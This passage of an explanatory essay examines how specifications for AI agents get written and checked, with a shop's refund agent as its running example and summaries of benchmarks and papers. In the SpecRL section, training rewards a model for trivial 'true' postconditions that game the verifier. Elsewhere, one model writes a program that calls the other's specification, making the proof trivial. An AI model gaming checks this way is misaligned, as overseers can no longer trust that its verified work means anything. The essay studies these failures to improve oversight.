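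Test drives can expose a car to hazards that nobody has listed, so part of the argument that a car is safe can be statistical. If a harm happens at an average rate of *p* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about *e⁻ᵖⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used this reasoning to compare driverless cars with human drivers in the United States, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher.

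By the same calculation, 30,000 refunds without harm would suggest that fewer than about one refund in 10,000 causes harm. That estimate would hold only while the agent and its customers stayed much the same, and it would cover only harms that somebody noticed. If Ana reads Ben's address in a message and says nothing, the shop will count that conversation as harmless.

### Plans that the analysts didn't foresee

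Hazard analysis was developed for machines with a fairly fixed set of behaviours. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that autonomous systems run for long periods, keep changing, and interact with people and their surroundings in ways that designers can hardly anticipate in full. An AI agent that plans well adds to the difficulty because it may reach its goal by a route no analyst considered.

STPA partly addresses this problem by defining an unsafe control action as a command in a particular context, regardless of the reason for the command. If paying a stranger's card is unsafe, it is unsafe whether the language model was confused, obeyed a thief or devised a plan to raise its ratings. A constraint on the payment therefore blocks it whatever the cause, including causes nobody has imagined.

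This works only while the analysts' list of commands is complete. Suppose the shop later lets the language model change customers' email addresses. Ana, who has lost access to an old account, asks for help and gives Ben's name by mistake. The model changes the address on Ben's account to hers, then sends Ben's order history to "Ben". The message satisfies *about(m) ⊆ {to(m)}* because both sides refer to Ben, but Ana reads it. Analysts could have found this hazard by working through the four types for "change address", but only if they had repeated the analysis when the shop added the command.

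When an agent can write and run its own programs, analysts can list "run program" as a command, but they can't list every context in which it is unsafe, because those contexts are as varied as the programs themselves. They get further by analysing the few points through which any program must act on the world, such as the connection to a payment service, where the possible commands are few enough to list.

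## Can AI systems write the missing specifications?

Hazard analysis depends on somebody thinking of the harm, and a language model may identify some harms that people miss. For instance, it might propose that an online shop's refunds must go back to the card used for payment. Before relying on such proposed requirements, the shop needs to know how often model-written specifications are right and how much using several models helps.

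Models could already do part of this work in 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), models read descriptions of code, such as comments and documentation, and wrote postconditions that a computer could check. These caught 64 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. That is about one in eight, according to Lahiri, and Daikon had missed some of them. Daikon learns only from a program's behavior, whereas a model can also read descriptions of its purpose. If a comment in the refund agent's code said "return the money to the original card", a model could turn it into *c(r) = k(r)*, and the code would fail the check.

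### Translating written requirements

Recent benchmarks measure how well models translate a complete description into a formal specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. For each problem, the model had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. It could run the verifier and revise its answer for up to 75 minutes.

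Hidden tests then checked whether the specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Each problem had 234 tests on average, and a specification passed only if it got all of them right. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests of what to accept |
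|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Three open models | 21.5–25.5% | 24.8–31.8% |

The gap between the two columns consists of specifications that accept everything they should but also something they shouldn't. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that was nearly one specification in five. These are the dangerous errors, because no failed proof will reveal them.

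A model that can solve a problem can't always specify it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly. *VeriContest* (2026) reports a similar gap on about 1,000 competition problems. The strongest of ten models wrote correct code for 97.51% of them but an adequate specification for only 57.16%, and it completed all three steps of specification, code and proof for 6.76%. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the graders run each specification on correct cases and on altered ones that it must reject. Both benchmarks date from May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may have narrowed.

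Having a model review the specification catches many of these faults, but far from all. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

All these scores measure how well models translate requirements that are already stated. Competition problems must state theirs so that competitors know what counts as a right answer. The refund agent's case would be similar if the shop's written policy already contained the rule about cards, but the scores don't show how often a model would propose that rule if the policy never mentioned it. Anthropic's experiment with 21 known bugs comes closer to measuring this, since Claude Mythos 5 had to infer each invariant from the code. It found 11 of the bugs by code review.

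### Why training can favour trivial specifications

Developers can also train a model specifically to write specifications. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A verifier can score answers automatically and reject false proofs, but it also accepts the postcondition *true*, which every program satisfies, and the precondition *false*, which no input meets.

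Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, show how this goes wrong and propose a remedy. Their model is given a finished program and must write its specification, along with any auxiliary invariants the proof needs. It receives a reward of 0.05 for producing readable code, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if the verifier accepts it. With only these rewards, the postcondition *true* would receive 0.50, while a serious specification that compiled but failed its proof would receive 0.20.

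Suppose a model makes eight attempts at specifying the refund agent. Seven include the one-refund rule but get a detail of the proof wrong, and the eighth is just *true*. Training compares each attempt's score with the average, about 0.24, and reinforces only the eighth because it alone scores above average. The verifier's verdict is a proxy objective that doesn't measure whether a specification serves its purpose, and the model learns to exploit that gap.

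The remedy is to add up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the language model then changes the results. One of the programs returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. It has these four tests:

| Input | Program's output | Altered output |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 |
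| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 |

A weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects the altered output 3 but accepts the others, so it receives a total reward of 0.625. A stronger specification also requires the result to be in the list. It rejects every altered output except 99 and receives 0.875. The verifier alone would have given both specifications 0.50.

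Huang and colleagues also give no reward for a specification that is trivial, changes the program, or assumes something it should prove. With this training, a small model with 7 billion parameters improved on 232 programs it hadn't trained on. Given eight attempts at each program, it produced a specification that the verifier accepted for 16.81% of the programs, up from 11.21%. Its specifications rejected 27.00% of altered outputs, up from 21.35%. GPT-5.1, a much larger model, scored 22.84% and 26.33% on the same two measures.

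These scores are low, but trials with a smaller model show that both halves of the reward matter. The specifications became weaker when training left out the altered outputs. When it left out the verifier, they rejected more wrong outputs, but the model could prove fewer specifications than before training.

The method also treats the program's behaviour as correct. It would therefore reward the model for writing the one-refund rule, which the refund agent's code follows, but teach it to leave out the rule about cards, which the verifier would reject.

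### Detecting weak specifications that look serious

Banning the word *true* doesn't stop a model from writing a specification that is almost as empty. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that calculates how many more rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too high. The program's postcondition requires only that the answer be at least 0, yet the benchmark it came from had labelled this specification strong.

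Their tool first tries to prove that the specification allows only one output for each input. If it can't, it looks for a modified program that the verifier still accepts but that gives a different output. For the ladder, it replaced the whole program with "return 0". If the only rung is at height 463 and the largest permitted step is 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. Both programs satisfy the specification, and anyone can rerun the check to confirm this.

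Of 3,910 programs that had passed verification, 3,323 had specifications that allowed more than one output. That total overstates the problem because one of the two benchmarks deliberately includes a weak specification for every task. A fairer figure comes from that benchmark's single-program files, where a language model had been asked to write strong specifications and 70.2% of those labelled strong were weak.

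Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a specification allowing only one output can still require the wrong one. For example, it could require a refund to go to whichever card the proposal names.

### Weak tests or a weak specification?

Models can also turn a specification into tests, which may expose what the specification leaves out. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave six coding agents detailed English specifications of 165 applications, without the programs, and had them write complete test suites. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, which are altered versions that each break one requirement. The score is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

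Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 55.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 50.1%. The other four stayed below 40%. Yet when the same agents wrote programs from these specifications, the best programs passed 92.7% of the reference tests. The agents evidently understood most of the requirements but didn't test them thoroughly. In one case, the specification required a search command to accept several files, and a mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests never supplied more than one file, so they missed the mutant.

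A mutant can survive because the tests are weak or because the specification never stated the requirement. Egashira and colleagues had to separate these causes while preparing the benchmark. They had two agents write programs and tests from each draft specification, then attributed every failure, including every surviving mutant, to either the agents' work or the draft. Another agent repaired the draft, and the cycle continued until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests.

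So most of the mutants that survived in the final results probably point to weak tests. A further trial supports this, since giving GPT-5.6 Sol the working program as well as the specification raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Ordinary documentation is much less complete. On 30 applications, the same model scored 25.5% with the benchmark's specifications but 4.0% with the developers' own documents.

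The refund agent's shop could sort its surviving mutants in the same way. Suppose a mutant pays a second refund and no test fails. If the written policy limits each order to one refund, the tests need to check that limit; otherwise, the policy needs to include it. But Egashira and colleagues could fill gaps in their drafts from reference tests that already recorded the right behaviour, and the shop has no such tests for cards.

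### One model specifies, another implements

If two models read the same policy separately, one may include a condition that the other omits. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this on the entry requirements of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or body mass index. One model wrote the requirements as a formal specification. The other, without seeing the specification's limits, wrote a program to determine eligibility. Maji then used Dafny to try to prove that the program and the specification always give the same answer.

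| Specification by | Program by | Proof succeeded | One model missed a condition | The models contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even two copies of the same model often disagreed, especially on longer texts. The proof succeeded for 78.6% of trials with up to three conditions but only 15.4% of those with eight or more. Some of this disagreement came from the design, because Maji told the first model to read literally and the second to consider what the trial's authors intended. No human had recorded the right answers, but a reader can still use each failed proof to find text to recheck.

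A successful proof is harder to interpret. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. The proof succeeded for 50 of 52 documents because the shared list left almost nothing on which the models' outputs could differ. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-nano once wrote a program that called the other model's specification, which made the proof trivial.

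The design can also hide omissions from the specification, because the second model's program receives only the variables that appear there. If the specifying model omits a limit on weight, the program doesn't receive the patient's weight, and the proof can succeed without the limit. This may partly explain why the pairing with the weaker model as specifier did so much better than the reverse. In the refund agent's case, if the specifying model left out the card used for payment, the program couldn't check it. The shop should therefore compare the two models' lists of conditions before it runs any proof.

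### Disagreement as a search method

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, a system that uses disagreement between candidate programs to decide what to ask the user. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with possible tests. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs, shows the user one of these inputs with a proposed output, and asks whether that output is right. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

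For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", one question for the user is whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, that rules out the programs that keep duplicates. The user has now specified how to treat duplicates, which the request left open, without having to think of the issue unprompted.

Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with the tool. The study was small and used benchmark problems, whose intended behaviour is clearer than that of most real software.

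Suppose a model writes ten versions of the refund agent from the instruction "refund customers who ask, up to the price of their order". Some versions will probably refuse a second refund on the same order and others will pay it. TiCoder would ask the shop about this case, and the answer would supply the one-refund rule. It would ask about cards only if at least one version handled them differently, so the question would not come up if all ten paid whichever card the customer named.

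Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) start from the same problem in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*. A request to create a file does not specify who should own it or who may read it, so many different programs satisfy the request. Their system, Astrogator, expresses the request in a formal language close to English, which the user can read and confirm. It then checks the generated code against this version and points out ambiguities for the user to settle. On 21 tasks in Ansible, a language for configuring computers, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. However, the user may not notice when the formal version omits a requirement, such as who should own the file.

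The same idea works on specifications written in ordinary language. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two worthwhile values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers collected answers from 12 models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

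Five of the models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow a public document called the Model Spec. Three models, including one of these five, judged whether the answers complied with the Model Spec. In the scenarios where the five disagreed most, the majority of judges faulted all five answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If such different answers all fail, the document may contain requirements that no answer can satisfy together. For example, a request for risky information might come from a genuine researcher. Refusing it would conflict with the instruction to assume good intentions, while granting it would break the safety rules.

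When a rule is missing, by contrast, the answers differ but all comply. This happened in 17.9% of a sample of scenarios with high disagreement among the five. In one, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe, and the document didn't make clear which response was better.

The percentages are rough because the judges often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If an objection from any one judge counts as a failure, the failure rate rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

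This method could find more of the refund agent's gaps than TiCoder, because it is designed to create conflicts. A scenario that sets helpfulness against fraud prevention might have a customer ask for a refund to a new card. If some models grant the request and others refuse, the shop learns that its policy doesn't cover cards. Another scenario might set openness against confidentiality by having Ana ask why she must wait until tomorrow. If one model cites a large refund to Ben and the others don't, the shop learns that it needs a rule about confidentiality. But neither method would reveal what Ana can infer from the refusal itself. Once the day's limit is reached, every version that obeys it refuses her, so there is no disagreement to detect.

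### Shared omissions

Looking only for disagreement between models misses gaps where they all behave the same way. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The judges faulted all five answers.

Models make the same mistakes far more often than independent guessers would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when the models are more accurate or have features in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no connection between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question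 wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Those figures come from questions with fixed answers, where a model errs by choosing wrongly rather than by leaving something out. The test suites of Egashira and colleagues are closer to the shop's problem, because a mutant survives when no test checks the behavior it changes. They compared three models on 12,130 mutants. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 54%, and adding those from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this only to 59%. Judging by the models' separate scores, about 18% of the mutants would have escaped all three if their misses had been independent, but 41% did. Similar training may not fully explain this overlap, since some mutants are harder to catch, but whatever the cause, combining the models' tests helped little.

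Agreement among models is much weaker evidence when they share blind spots. Suppose each model overlooks 40% of the rules that a shop needs. If they do so independently, all five of five models will overlook a given rule about 1% of the time, because *0.4⁵* is about 0.01. Now suppose that every model overlooks the same 30% of the rules, which is three-quarters of what each one misses. Each model still overlooks 40% of the rules, but all five now overlook a given rule 30% of the time, and adding more models with the same blind spot can't lower that figure.

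The shop can still benefit from using several models if it doesn't rely on a majority vote. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If only one of the 15 models proposed the rule about cards, a vote would discard it, but the shop would find it by reading every proposal. The shop would also have to read many useless proposals, but it could reject those one by one.

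The shop needs another source of ideas to find what all the models overlook. Agarwal and colleagues found that hacks written by human competitors, who had studied particular programs and were trying to break them, exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. The shop could likewise pay people to try to cheat the refund agent. It could also give the models its fraud reports and customer complaints as well as its policy.

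## Why does deciding what to specify remain with people?

One language model can propose the rule about cards and another can criticise it, but the rule binds the refund agent only when somebody at the shop accepts it. People who say that specifications need humans may mean that humans must write them, check them, or have the authority to decide what they require. The first claim is false, because models can already write specifications. The second is partly true. The third is the strongest, though it concerns who should decide rather than what machines can do.

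### Writing the specification

Models already write specifications, if not reliably, and the main proposal for proof-based AI safety doesn't require people to write them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | Kind of specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges assesses safety from their intuitions and preferences |
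| 2 | Text in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal conditions for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI generates and people audit in full |
| 6 | Hand-written formal conditions for comprehensive properties, which take great effort to express |
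| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context |

The ranking of specifications doesn't depend on who writes them, since people write the conditions at levels 3 and 6 and AI generates those at level 5. Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in AI to make good specifications easier to obtain. AI systems could suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones and generate cases in which two candidates differ. But even level 7 depends on people, because it specifies whatever humans want.

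### The user as the only oracle

Software testers use the word *oracle* for whatever determines the right output for a given input. Lahiri argues that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". What the user wants exists only in the user's head, so a verifier has nothing to compare the specification with.

Tests, altered outputs and comments in the code can stand in for the user on many questions, and they sometimes reveal mistakes that people miss. In one evaluation that Lahiri describes, automatic checks found three specifications that human reviewers had labelled wrongly and two that contained copy-and-paste errors. But each of these substitutes depends on a judgement that somebody made earlier. For example, a test that checks whether the agent refuses a second refund is evidence of what the shop wants only because someone at the shop wanted second refunds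 to be refused.

Users may not have an answer to give, though the comparison with an oracle also assumes that they do. Mike Dodds, who plans projects for Galois, a company that sells formal methods, has often found this. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, he describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that they have never thought about the situation. When he adds that allowing it would also permit some other behaviour, they don't know about that either.

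These clients have not yet decided what they want, so there is no intention for a model to discover. A model might predict what a client would decide after a week's thought, and a good prediction could save the client that week. But the prediction would be right only if it matched the decision the client would have made.

### A refund that no data can settle

Suppose a customer's card has expired, her bank returns the refund, and she asks for the money on her new card. The rule *c(r) = k(r)* requires the agent to refuse. Should the shop add an exception?

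The shop looks at 1,000 requests like this, each for $40. It finds that 980 came from honest customers and 20 from thieves who had broken into somebody else's account. Staff could check each customer's identity for $5, and suppose these checks would catch every thief. The shop has three options:

| Rule | Honest customers go without | Thieves receive | Staff time costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | $39,200 | $0 | $0 |
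| Pay every request | $0 | $800 | $0 |
| Check, then pay | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |

If the shop counts only its own cash, it should refuse every request, which keeps all the money. If it weighs every dollar lost equally, no matter who loses it, it should pay every request, since $800 is the smallest loss in the table. If it considers a dollar in a thief's hands more than 6.25 times as bad as a dollar of staff time, it should check, because losing $800 to thieves is then worse than spending $5,000 of staff time (6.25 × $800 = $5,000).

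More data would improve estimates of how many requests are fraudulent and what a check costs, but it wouldn't show how much worse a theft is than an expense. Records of past decisions would show what staff did, which may not be what they should have done. Consumer law might forbid the shop to refuse, but the legislators who wrote it would have had to weigh the same losses.

A model could draw up this table and suggest further options, such as a gift card. The shop could even let the model choose how to weigh the losses. Nothing in mathematics prevents that, but the shop would still have decided to adopt the model's choice, and customers could hold the shop responsible for the result. The case for human authority rests on this responsibility and on people bearing the losses.

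### Why contracts have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on economics and law to argue that attempts to anticipate every case like the shop's expired card routinely fall short. Economists study how a *principal*, such as an employer, can get an *agent*, such as an employee, to act in the principal's interests. The ideal is a *complete contingent contract*, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world.

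Even a simple contract falls short of this ideal. If a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the wording still requires the farmer to deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer to pay for peas that arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for such gaps, and the refund agent illustrates some of them. Nobody thought of the rule about cards. Nobody could state the secrecy rule because the model didn't include message text, much as a contract can't usefully depend on something no court can verify. Writing an exception for every way a card can stop working might not be worth the effort.

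Contracts can also be incomplete by design. If the parties expect to learn more, they may do better to leave a term open and renegotiate it later or let a court fill it in. A shop that has never dealt with an expired card might sensibly wait for a few cases before writing the exception.

Incomplete contracts work because people fill the gaps from outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. A human worker whose contract paid only for boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. In effect, law and custom add *implied terms* to her contract.

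The missing term is more complicated than "never break a vase". If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, perhaps the worker should let the vase fall. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods, perhaps she shouldn't.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful in the circumstances, instead of having designers build in a fixed set of norms. A refund agent with that ability might refuse to send money to a stranger's card even though no rule forbade it.

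This would relieve people of much of the work of filling gaps, but current models do it unevenly, as the wide range of cheating rates on CheatBench shows. Even if an agent predicted the community's judgement well, that judgement would still be the community's to make. Human workers and their employers likewise turn to lawyers and courts in unclear cases.

### Vague words and divided groups

Some requirements are hard to formalise because their key words have no sharp boundary. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. "Harm" is a vague predicate, meaning that people disagree about whether it applies in borderline cases. Few people would say the agent harmed Ana if she had to wait a day for her refund, but many would if she had to wait a year. A formal rule needs an exact number of days, and nothing in the meaning of "harm" makes 30 a better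 choice than 31.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. But a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its internals, and "harmful" would be just as vague. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a rule against "harmful bias", since the meaning of both words depends on context.

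People can also agree on what every word means and still want different rules. Three groups have a stake in the expired cards, and each might rank the options by its own interests:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with expired cards | Pay | Check | Refuse |
| Customers whose accounts thieves have entered | Check | Refuse | Pay |
| The shop's owners | Refuse | Pay | Check |

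Suppose each group has one vote. Paying beats checking, checking beats refusing, and refusing beats paying, each by two votes to one. Whichever rule the shop adopts, a majority prefers another. The result depends on the order of the votes, which somebody has to choose.

Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions and always produce a consistent group ranking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a society can't derive a coherent ranking based only on how well each person expects to do. It has to decide collectively which values to pursue, and some people's values won't be chosen.

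Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to settle how much risk is acceptable. They suggest the result could be a *societal risk curve*, which states how many harmful events of each size society will tolerate in a year. For the refund agent, this might mean at most one misdirected payment a week and one leaked address in ten years. A verifier could check whether the agent stays within these limits, but it couldn't determine what they should be.

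Their paper concentrates on the technical side of the problem. Stanczak and colleagues say more about participation, arguing that the gaps in a language model's objectives are an opportunity to involve a wide range of people in filling them. Involving more people would make the decision fairer, but the groups could still disagree.

### Learning preferences instead of writing rules

Many researchers would rather have AI systems learn what people want than have someone write it down. This approach has merit because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to state the rule behind it. Training on such judgements has produced today's chat assistants, and it can capture thousands of small exceptions that no author would think to list.

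In the usual method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward *r* to their choices. According to the standard formula, the probability that somebody prefers response *y₁* to response *y₂* is:

*exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))*

Suppose 100 people consider the expired card. Seventy always prefer to pay, and 30 always prefer to refuse. The best fit gives payment a reward that is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But the fit would be the same if all 100 people were unsure and each chose payment 70% of the time. The learned reward therefore doesn't show whether the group is divided or uncertain. An agent that maximises it will always pay, although nobody decided that the majority should prevail.

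A more ambitious approach is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dalrymple and colleagues include among the ways to obtain a specification. It treats the human and the AI system as two players with the same reward, which only the human knows. The AI system does best by watching, asking and accepting correction. A refund agent that worked this way could ask the shop what to do with its first expired card, instead of applying a formula whose author never considered the case. A verifier could then check a property of the whole interaction, such as whether the agent provably benefits the human.

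When a system learns a reward from behaviour, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. People also can't usually read the learned reward, so they can't audit it as they could a formula.

Even a perfect learner would need someone to decide whose preferences to learn. The refund agent would pay every request if it learned from customers with expired cards, and refuse every request if it learned from the shop's owners. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a community's norms aren't just the sum of its members' preferences. A customer may want her refund immediately and still support a rule that makes everyone, including her, prove who they are. Learning can replace much of the writing and some of the checking, but people still have to choose whom the system learns from and how it combines their preferences.

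### Do adequate specifications exist?

People can only decide what a specification requires if somebody can express their decision precisely. People have doubted that this is possible for almost as long as program verification has existed. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that many real programs change too much, and need specifications that are too complex, for formal verification to be easy to justify. An earlier version of their paper opens with the logician J. Barkley Rosser asking how someone who offers a precise definition of logical correctness will show that it is the same as his own vague, intuitive idea. For Rosser, the mathematician's intuition remains "the final authority".

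In August 2026, Ivan Gavran revisited the paper's objections in light of AI. Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), a summary that software wrote and a person reviewed, gives three reasons for the renewed interest in verification: people understand less of the code that AI agents write and need other reasons to trust it, new tools make verification quicker to adopt, and companies increasingly have to compete on correctness as code becomes easy to generate. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) also expects AI to make formal verification mainstream. These changes weaken the complaint that verification takes too much work, but they don't answer Rosser's question, because a proof that is easier to produce is no better evidence that a definition matches what people meant.

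Dodds thinks this problem would soon become obvious if proofs were easy to produce. He expects engineers would verify every compiler and microkernel (the small core of some operating systems), then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Compilers and microkernels suit verification because they have clear boundaries and their specifications are mathematically simple, widely accepted and stable. He believes most other software has no coherent specification.

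His main example is the PDF document format. It has a well-maintained standard, and billions of devices can open PDF files. But many of these files break the standard, and each PDF reader repairs the mistakes in its own way, because users blame the software when a file won't open. In a large collection that Galois studied, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. After several years of work, the company had a formal specification that neither described what real PDF readers do nor established what they should do.

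Galois sells formal methods, so it had good reason to hope for a better result. But one difficult format and one company's clients don't show that most systems can't be specified. Dodds also objects mainly to *complete* specifications, and he praises test cases because they are useful while covering very little. The shop can write *c(r) = k(r)* without a complete theory of refunds.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, criticises guaranteed safe AI more directly. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use, and he supports verification as one approach among several. But he sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. He argues that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world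 model is accurate enough. He would rather have researchers ask directly what could go wrong.

He cites a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to formally verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says such verification would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A narrower specification would require far less knowledge of biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Their other examples include machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in permitted places. They also recommend specifying a whole system when its parts are too hard to specify. For instance, engineers can require a car to avoid collisions without defining what it means for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

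This is a good answer for the machines it covers, but somebody has to choose the pathogens, and a machine that provably refuses 100 of them might still make one that nobody listed. Sceptics add that many of the most serious AI risks can't be reduced to a list. A real photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a chatbot's developers couldn't prevent disinformation by checking only whether each picture is real. The two sides could probably agree about the refund agent, but they disagree about how much of AI safety is like it.

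### Can people understand what they approve?

If a model writes the shop's specification, the owner's approval means little unless she can tell what the formulas allow. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this ability in an experiment with 62 adults at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

The participants judged plans for a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team's robots had to avoid the red ones, reach a flag and bring it home. Each question showed a starting position and a specification in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for what must be true during particular periods of time. The participants had to choose one of three answers:

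- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- Some plans that satisfy the specification can lose.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.

Participants first received instructions and practice questions with feedback, then answered 30 questions drawn at random from a set of 60. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned extra money for correct answers.

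On average, participants got 45% of the answers right. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that they did would have scored about 50%. The English text, the decision trees and the length of the formulas made no detectable difference. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were only 13 of the 62.

Participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. A specification that allows a loss is missing a condition that the blue team needs, so people were worst at noticing the kind of gap that a verifier can't report. They were also almost as confident when wrong as when right.

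In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Foy, 2023), Siu acknowledges that even specialists don't usually train for this kind of check, and his team doesn't claim that the score would carry over to real robots. But each set of rules was no longer than a paragraph, and Siu notes that real systems have much longer ones.

Trained readers do better on simpler tasks. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students on a specification course interpreted symbols in the formal language Z correctly 89% of the time, but incomplete operations only 63% of the time. In another study, people who knew temporal logic were generally good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes translating English into formulas. It seems easier to say what a formula means than to work out everything it permits. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications,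 and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. *Formal authority* is the right to make a choice, and *real authority* is the ability to put one's choice into practice. An owner who signs a formula she has misread has formal authority over the refund agent, but whoever wrote the formula has the real authority, or nobody does if a model wrote it.

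The shop's owner can recover some authority if the tool gives her cases to judge instead of formulas. The developers who judged code more accurately with TiCoder answered questions about particular inputs and outputs. The owner may not see that *c(r) = k(r)* excludes customers with expired cards, but she can easily say whether a customer whose card expired last month should get her $40. Her answer settles that case, but she still has to rely on someone or something else to bring her the cases that matter.

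## How can a system be kept safe while its specification is incomplete?

The shop's owner can only decide cases that somebody brings to her, so the refund agent will probably start work with at least one rule missing. Some designs are meant to limit the damage when this happens. Each provides some protection but makes the agent less useful, and they differ in which missing rules they guard against.

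### Permitting only listed actions

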